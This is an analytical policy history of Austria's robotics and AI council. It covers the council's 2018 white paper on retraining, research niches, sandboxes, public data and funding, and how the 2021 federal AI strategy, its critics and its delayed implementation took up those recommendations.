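The council put training and retraining first among its short-term measures, partly because industry was already complaining that a shortage of skilled workers held back growth. It listed mechanical engineering, mechatronics, automation, electrical engineering, mathematics, computer science and statistics as subjects for training, along with project management and the ability to fit new technology into a particular workplace. It called for "extensive" retraining and suggested considering support from labour market policy, but did not say how many training places Austria needed or who would pay for them.

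The council also proposed that the whole population acquire basic digital skills and that teachers learn modern teaching methods, but it gave no curriculum, deadline or responsible body for either. It was slightly more specific about women in technical jobs, asking politicians to strengthen and expand existing programmes for girls and women and to remove open and hidden barriers to their careers. It considered this essential for responsible technology and for the supply of skilled workers, but set no target or budget against which to judge whether the government had done enough.

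The most concrete education proposal is in the chapter on public awareness. The council wanted kindergartens and schools to visit research laboratories, and universities to receive resources for these visits. Children could already program robots in workshops at TU Wien and the University of Applied Sciences Technikum Wien. Council members Kugi and Engelhardt-Nowitzki headed the institute and the department that ran these workshops. A ministry could have paid for more of them within months, but they would not have helped a 50-year-old warehouse worker.

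Such workers faced other dangers besides unemployment. The council cited the economist David Autor, who did not expect paid work to shrink overall but thought it might split into demanding jobs for the well educated and simple manual jobs that were not worth automating. The council added that assistance software could enable people with few qualifications to do more complex work, as when a navigation system lets a taxi driver work without knowing the city. The software may keep such jobs open to people who would otherwise have none, but it may also lower pay because more people can do the work.

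The council wanted "suitable measures" against precarious employment but did not name any. According to the OECD, a 2008 Austrian reform brought social contributions for independent contractors into line with those for ordinary employees, and the number of such contractors then fell sharply. The council could have proposed extending this approach to new forms of work, which would have given the minister a specific measure to accept or reject.

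The council asked for an open debate on social protection for people shut out of work altogether, and on how people and machines should share paid and unpaid work. It wanted the debate to be independent of party ideology and to involve exchange with other European countries. Ideology would probably have been hard to keep out, because who should support people without an income is one of the questions that divide parties.

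### Niches, use cases and sandboxes

The council thought Austria had excellent research specialists but no overall strategy with a clear vision, and that the country was too small to have the money and staff to cover every field. It therefore recommended that Austria occupy niches within an international network rather than measure itself against China, the United States, Japan or Germany. Research should build on fields in which both Austrian universities and companies were already strong, and companies should take part from the beginning so that promising results would not stall before reaching production.

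This was sensible advice, but the council only listed the subjects Austrian researchers worked on, from the control of robot arms to machine learning, without choosing any as a niche. Several members led research groups in the field, so they may have found it awkward to say whose work should get less money.

The council proposed that the government quickly identify use cases, meaning industries or applications in which Austria could adopt the technology early and learn from it. The government would then separate unproblematic cases from sensitive ones. Software that predicts when a machine part will wear out could probably go straight into use. A robot that lifts patients would first have to be shown to work in a sandbox or testbed, where researchers, companies and politicians could learn from its failures. The lessons from all use cases would shape the rules for public funding.

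The ministry already knew of the idea of protected trials. Scherk and colleagues had pointed to the test environments for automated driving due to start in 2017 and suggested similar measures for other fields of AI. The council added the sorting by risk and the link to funding policy.

The white paper's glossary defines a sandbox as an isolated area in which no action affects the outside world, and a testbed as a scientific platform for experiments. This definition of a sandbox suits software, or a lifting robot that practises on dummies, but not the later stage when the robot lifts real patients and its mistakes have real effects. In a regulatory sandbox, which is designed for that stage, an authority supervises a limited trial and advises the company on the rules, or sometimes relaxes them. The glossary leaves some doubt about whether the council meant this kind of sandbox. The council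 also did not say whether it wanted authorities to have such powers, or who would decide that a product was ready to leave the sandbox.

Austria's Financial Market Authority opened a regulatory sandbox for financial technology companies in 2020. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to take part in at least one sandbox for AI in general.

### Public data and public money

The council saw data as a resource for business and research, and asked how researchers might use data that public bodies collect, such as health records. It wanted a discussion and then a strategy that protected citizens' legitimate interests, but did not recommend opening the data. Hospital records could help researchers train software to detect cancer earlier, but removing patients' names is not always enough to hide who they are. Since 2022, researchers have been able to use detailed official statistics through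 the Austrian Micro Data Center at Statistics Austria, the national statistical office. In 2025, the EU adopted common rules for health records in its regulation on a European Health Data Space. Most of the provisions on research access will apply from 2029.

In the summary, the council recommended "targeted and significant" public investment in robotics and AI, including the infrastructure for using them. In the chapter itself, it described the investment only as "targeted". Neither passage gives a sum, so it is unclear how large an increase would count as significant.

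According to press reports at the time, about 24% of the funding from the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG), or roughly 100 million euros a year, was going to this field, and the amount was rising. Germany had just announced around three billion euros in additional money by 2025 and 100 new professorships. Austria had a little more than a tenth of Germany's population, so an increase on the same scale would have meant about 320 million euros over the whole period, or some 45 million a year, and ten or eleven professorships. The FFG's 100 million a year was more than that, but it was existing funding, while the German money was additional. The council could have used such a comparison to explain what it meant by "significant".

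Austria has since gained some of the infrastructure and specialisation the council had in mind. In March 2025, EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, selected Austria to host one of its "AI factories", which offer companies and researchers computing power and expert support. The Austrian Science Fund finances Bilateral AI, a research cluster led from Johannes Kepler University in Linz, whose researchers want to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The council described this hybrid approach in 2018 but did not propose that Austria specialise in it.

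## How the paper was received and what the federal AI strategy took from it

### Strategy in small steps

The council doubted that anyone could plan AI policy far ahead, because the technology was changing too fast for planners ever to have complete information. It therefore advised the government against a *großer Wurf*, a single grand design, and recommended "strategizing". The glossary's definition of this word covers almost any long-term planning, but in the closing chapter the council more clearly recommends that the government proceed in small steps, monitor research and technology continuously, and build in regular reviews. The government should begin with quick successes and urgent measures against harm, while starting the slower work on schools, social protection and innovation policy. The members took the same view of their own text, which they called provisional.

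Suppose the first version of the strategy pays for courses in invoice processing, and a year later the monitoring shows that software handles most invoices. Under a fixed plan, the courses might continue until the money runs out, but a yearly review could let the government spend it on something more useful.

This was good advice, and the council's own mistaken judgement about general intelligence shows why reviews are necessary. But the council did not say who should do the monitoring, how often reviews should happen or what findings should require a change. It also overlooked that a government that can revise its strategy at any time can quietly drop the targets it has missed. Publishing deadlines and measurable targets in advance would prevent this, but the council did not ask for either.

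### Participation or persuasion

The council wanted people from research, business, education, health, housing and transport to help make the strategy, along with ordinary citizens. It took the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI as its model for involving citizens. The Université de Montréal had presented seven draft principles in November 2017, and several hundred people discussed them in workshops. Participants could change the text, and the final version, which came out shortly after the white paper, had ten principles, including one on environmental sustainability.

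The white paper is less clear about what participation was for. The members wrote that citizens should form their own view of the opportunities and risks, and that politicians had to take their needs and fears seriously. Yet the recommendation gives the purpose as informing and educating the public and increasing acceptance. These aims can conflict, because participation that works well could lower acceptance if well-informed citizens decide that they do not want robots in nursing homes. The council did not say whether the government would then have to change its plans, or at least explain why it would not.

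The council's members blamed much of the public's fear on science fiction and a lack of factual information. The ministry's 2017 survey suggests that this was at most part of the explanation, because respondents' attitudes depended on what the robot would do. Far more would have let a robot support them while walking than operate on them.

In the council's defence, public acceptance can be a legitimate result of a fair process, and the members did write that it would grow only if politicians took people's fears seriously. But the first measures they proposed, school and kindergarten visits to research laboratories and an interactive website run by the council, would have informed people without giving them any influence over the strategy. The council left formats that might have given them influence for later.

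### The cabinet submission

On 23 November 2018, one day after the white paper was presented, Hofer and Margarete Schramböck, the minister for digital and economic affairs, signed BMVIT and BMDW's *Bundesstrategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018). In this submission, they asked the cabinet to approve work on a federal strategy under the working title Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030 (AIM AT 2030). They named the white paper as one basis for the strategy, together with international studies and the European Commission's plan of April 2018, and promised to draft the strategy in close coordination with the council. Given this timing, officials had probably either seen the white paper in advance or planned the strategy without waiting for it.

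Two of the submission's eleven aims, on recognising dangers in time and on a legal framework for safe use, closely follow the wording of the council's mandate. This similarity is poor evidence of the council's influence, because the mandate predates the council's advice.

Other aims are closer to the council's proposals. The ministers wanted Austrian research to reach the world's top level "in key areas or niches", which combines the council's advice to specialise with a more ambitious goal. They also planned public dialogues with civil society, and justified them better than the council had. They wanted the dialogues to promote social participation, freedom of action and self-determination, and did not mention acceptance.

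The ministers set separate aims for AI services in public administration and for AI in health care. Their aim of responsible use for the common good included reducing dependence on global monopolies. Their most striking addition was the introduction of AI in policing and criminal investigation. The day before, Hofer had told parliament that Austria would not use facial recognition to find criminals in railway stations. The two positions are compatible, since police can use AI for other tasks, such as searching seized files. But the submission does not repeat Hofer's limit or set another, despite the council's warning about software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

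Seven working groups were to prepare the strategy:

| Working group | Lead ministry |
|---|---|
| Research and innovation | Technology |
| Infrastructure for industrial leadership | Technology |
| AI in the public sector | Digital and economic affairs |
| AI in industry and business | Digital and economic affairs |
| Governance, security and law | Digital and economic affairs |
| Society, ethics and the labour market | Social affairs |
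| Skills, education and training | Education |

Dividing the work among ministries solved one of the council's problems, which was that its recommendations concerned many ministries but it reported to only one. However, the ministers put the economics ministry in charge of the group on law and did not name the justice or interior ministry among the participants, although any ministry could join. The groups were to start in January 2019 and deliver an interim report in May. The ministers planned to present the finished strategy in the third quarter of that year.

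The two ministries also produced a short brochure, BMIMI's *AIM AT 2030*, which covers the same seven fields. *AIM AT 2030* says that only a broad social dialogue can settle who is responsible for the actions of AI systems. The council had already said that responsibility must remain with people, and the ministries could have started the dialogue from that position.

### Press and parliament

There is little evidence of how people outside the ministries received the white paper. A science journalist at a Vienna daily summarised it on 1 December 2018, calling its statements general but important. The journalist thought Austria was hardly early, since Germany had just announced a strategy with a large budget. The article also mentioned a public consultation planned for around Easter 2019.

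Hofer, the minister who had received the paper, was the main speaker on the subject in parliament. On 6 December he told the Federal Council, the upper house, that the robotics council was very important (Hofer, 2018). He asked what would happen to drones if the 5G network failed, and suggested that driving schools might survive by offering safety training. He seems to have found the council more useful for the questions it raised than for its answers, since the speech does not mention the white paper, then only two weeks old, or any of its recommendations.

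No statement on the white paper is known from the Chamber of Labour, industry or the opposition parties, but this does not show that they were indifferent. Kuba and Höller had already represented employees and industry on the council, so their organisations had less reason to comment afterwards.

### Two years late

The working groups met as planned in early 2019. In *AIM AT 2030*, the ministry official Wiesmüller (2019) reported that 150 experts from research, business and administration took part. There were also international conferences, a meeting of interested organisations and online consultations. Participation was much broader than in the nine-member council, but the participants were still largely experts.

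The interim report was due in May 2019, but that month the coalition collapsed after the publication of a secretly filmed video of the Freedom Party's leader. Hofer left the ministry and a caretaker government of experts took over. According to BMDW and BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a later cabinet submission, the ministries could not finish the strategy as intended, so they summarised the experts' results in a report and presented it to the cabinet in October 2019. A new coalition of the conservative People's Party and the Greens resumed the work in spring 2020.

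Hofer and Schramböck announced that they would present the strategy at the technology conference in Alpbach in August 2019. Schramböck presented it two years later, in August 2021, with the Green climate minister Leonore Gewessler, whose ministry had taken over responsibility for technology.

The political upheaval explains much of the delay, but the new government had the experts' report from the start and still took more than a year and a half to produce the strategy. Maria Theresia Niss, a member of parliament for the People's Party, also blamed the pandemic. One advantage of the delay was that the ministries could take account of the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021.

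### What the strategy took over

The BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) cites the white paper twice in its main chapters. It mentions the council's term "autonomous cognitive systems" when defining AI, and credits the council with laying the foundations for the national debate on ethics. Like the white paper, the strategy rejects a *großer Wurf* (grand design), because technology moves faster than politics. It describes itself as "agile" and promises regular evaluation and updates.

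| The council's proposal (2018) | The strategy's counterpart (2021) | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps with regular reviews | An "agile" strategy | Promised, without dates |
| Continuous monitoring of technology | An observatory for AI's effects on work and the economy | To be examined |
| Citizens help to develop the strategy | A broad and continuous public dialogue | Promised, but after publication |
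| Sandboxes for sensitive uses | Regulatory sandboxes in strategic fields | To be examined |
| Tools for certification and auditing | Concepts for auditing AI systems | To be examined |
| Review of the legal framework | A search for gaps and obstacles in the law | Promised, with changes if necessary |
| "Targeted and significant" public investment | Continued and expanded public funding | Promised, without a sum |

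The strategy overlaps considerably with the white paper, but this does not prove that the ideas came from the council. The strategy closely follows European plans, and many other governments and experts were discussing sandboxes and audits by 2021. Some of the council's influence may also have come through the EU, since the strategy bases its ethics on the guidelines of the European High-Level Expert Group, to which Köszegi and Coeckelbergh belonged.

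The strategy is clearer about sandboxes than the white paper. It explicitly refers to regulatory sandboxes, limited to a certain area, period or group of users, and adds that legislators could use the results to write better rules.

The strategy is weaker on participation. More than 160 experts contributed, but the strategy acknowledges that not every group could be included and promises to involve the others in its further development. The council had wanted citizens to take part before there was a strategy, but by 2021 they could at best influence how the government carried it out.

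The ministries also went beyond the white paper: they wanted to use AI against climate change, make labelling of AI systems compulsory and require public bodies to buy only trustworthy AI. Policing was no longer among the aims, though the government would examine how AI could help fight cybercrime. According to BMDW and BMK, machines could support administrative decisions that directly and significantly affect people, but must not make them. This position is hard to reconcile with the law of September 2026 that allows fully automated decisions in administrative procedures.

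### "A declaration of intent"

Critics objected to the strategy mainly because it lacked funding and definite commitments. Members of parliament had asked about a budget months earlier, and the minister replied in a written answer (Austrian Parliament, 2021) that the specific recommendations and next steps were in final coordination and would appear with the strategy. When the strategy came out, APA-Science's *"Menschzentrierte" KI-Strategie ohne Finanzierungspfad* reported that, unlike the German strategy, it contained no binding funding commitments. The ministers pointed to existing programmes and a planned technical university in Upper Austria. Gewessler also mentioned seven million euros for AI projects on climate and the environment.

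Parliament's discussion programme, *Politik am Ring*, devoted its episode of 18 October 2021, *Zurück aus der Zukunft*, to the dispute. The presenter quoted a joint statement by several research institutions that called the strategy "a bitter disappointment". Clemens Wasner of the association AI Austria said that Austria had no strategy, only a declaration of intent at the level of 2018, while Germany, Italy and Slovenia had set aside hundreds of millions of euros. The presenter also cited the Linz computer scientist Sepp Hochreiter, who said the strategy lacked any support for basic research.

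The opposition parties largely agreed. Petra Oberrauner, a Social Democrat, noted that the government still had to examine many of its own proposals, while other countries were already evaluating theirs. Gerhard Deimek of the Freedom Party, which had led the technology ministry when the work began, said that at the presentation the ministers had spoken of about 200 million euros a year. That money did not appear in any budget. Helmut Brandstätter of the liberal party NEOS said that 18 of Austria's 22 universities had done research on AI but lacked the means to expand it.

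Süleyman Zorba of the Greens accepted the criticism but called the strategy a foundation on which the government could build. Niss argued that an agile strategy would become more specific over time. That is a fair description of strategizing, but the idea can also excuse a vague text. Of the 64 measures in the strategy's summary table, about a dozen commit the government, wholly or in part, only to examining something. Many of the others use verbs such as "support", "strive for" or "push ahead", and the table gives no deadlines or sums of money that would let anyone check progress.

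Wasner was wrong that Austria could no longer influence the EU's rules, which was why he found the strategy's attention to regulation paradoxical. The AI Act was still a draft, and Austria took part in the negotiations as a member state until the Act was adopted in 2024.

The complaint about implementation has held up better. In February 2023 Brandstätter and colleagues asked which measures the government had carried out, excluding those still in progress (Gewessler, 2023). After ChatGPT arrived, the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) wrote in *Austria's AI strategy is flawed* that the strategy offered good ideas but that not much had happened yet.

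Digital education became a compulsory subject in lower secondary schools in autumn 2022, as planned in the federal AI strategy. According to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of national AI policies, three Austrian funding agencies supported basic and applied research under the title "AI Mission Austria" in 2022 and 2023.

The promised revision came only in 2024, after three years in which language models had transformed the field. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes a new implementation plan that updated the measures and gave all twelve ministries specific tasks. Each ministry had to pay for its own tasks because the strategy still had no dedicated budget. BMK's *Umsetzungsplan 2024* (2024) includes chapters on monitoring, measuring success and continuous updating, which are the core of what the council had recommended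 six years earlier. The court of audit later reviewed AI in the federal administration, including the strategy, its costs and the bodies responsible (Rechnungshof, 2025).

### The end of the council

The council continued after 2019, although some accounts say it ended that year, presumably because the government fell. RTR's *Künstliche Intelligenz & Robotik* (2020), an event notice from Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, still calls Köszegi the council's chair in November 2020, as does Politik am Ring in October 2021.

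On that programme, Köszegi recalled a call from Swiss radio in 2017. The reporters were surprised that Austria was founding a "robot council" and wanted to know what it would do. Köszegi said Austria had been a pioneer in Europe then, but now came last because its strategy was late. Köszegi, who chaired the government's own advisory council, was among the critics of the delay, but attributed it to the changes of government.

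The council probably ended soon afterwards. Mara was appointed for four years in 2017, and Coeckelbergh's membership ended in 2021, which suggests that the terms expired, although the exact date and any formal decision remain uncertain. The government had apparently stopped relying on the council by then. In 2018 the ministers had promised to work closely with it, but their submission of September 2021 mentions it only as part of the strategy's history. They assigned a working group of ministries to carry out the strategy, and the group was to consult experts from research, business and civil society.

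The council's closest successor dates from 2024, when the government set up an AI service desk at RTR with a scientific advisory board. According to a speech published by the Austrian Parliament, the desk advises citizens and companies on the law, and the board advises the desk on ethical, technical and legal questions. The speaker stressed that the desk was not meant to carry out the whole AI strategy, and acknowledged calls to involve the social partners, the organisations that represent employers and employees. The council had included members from both sides from the beginning.
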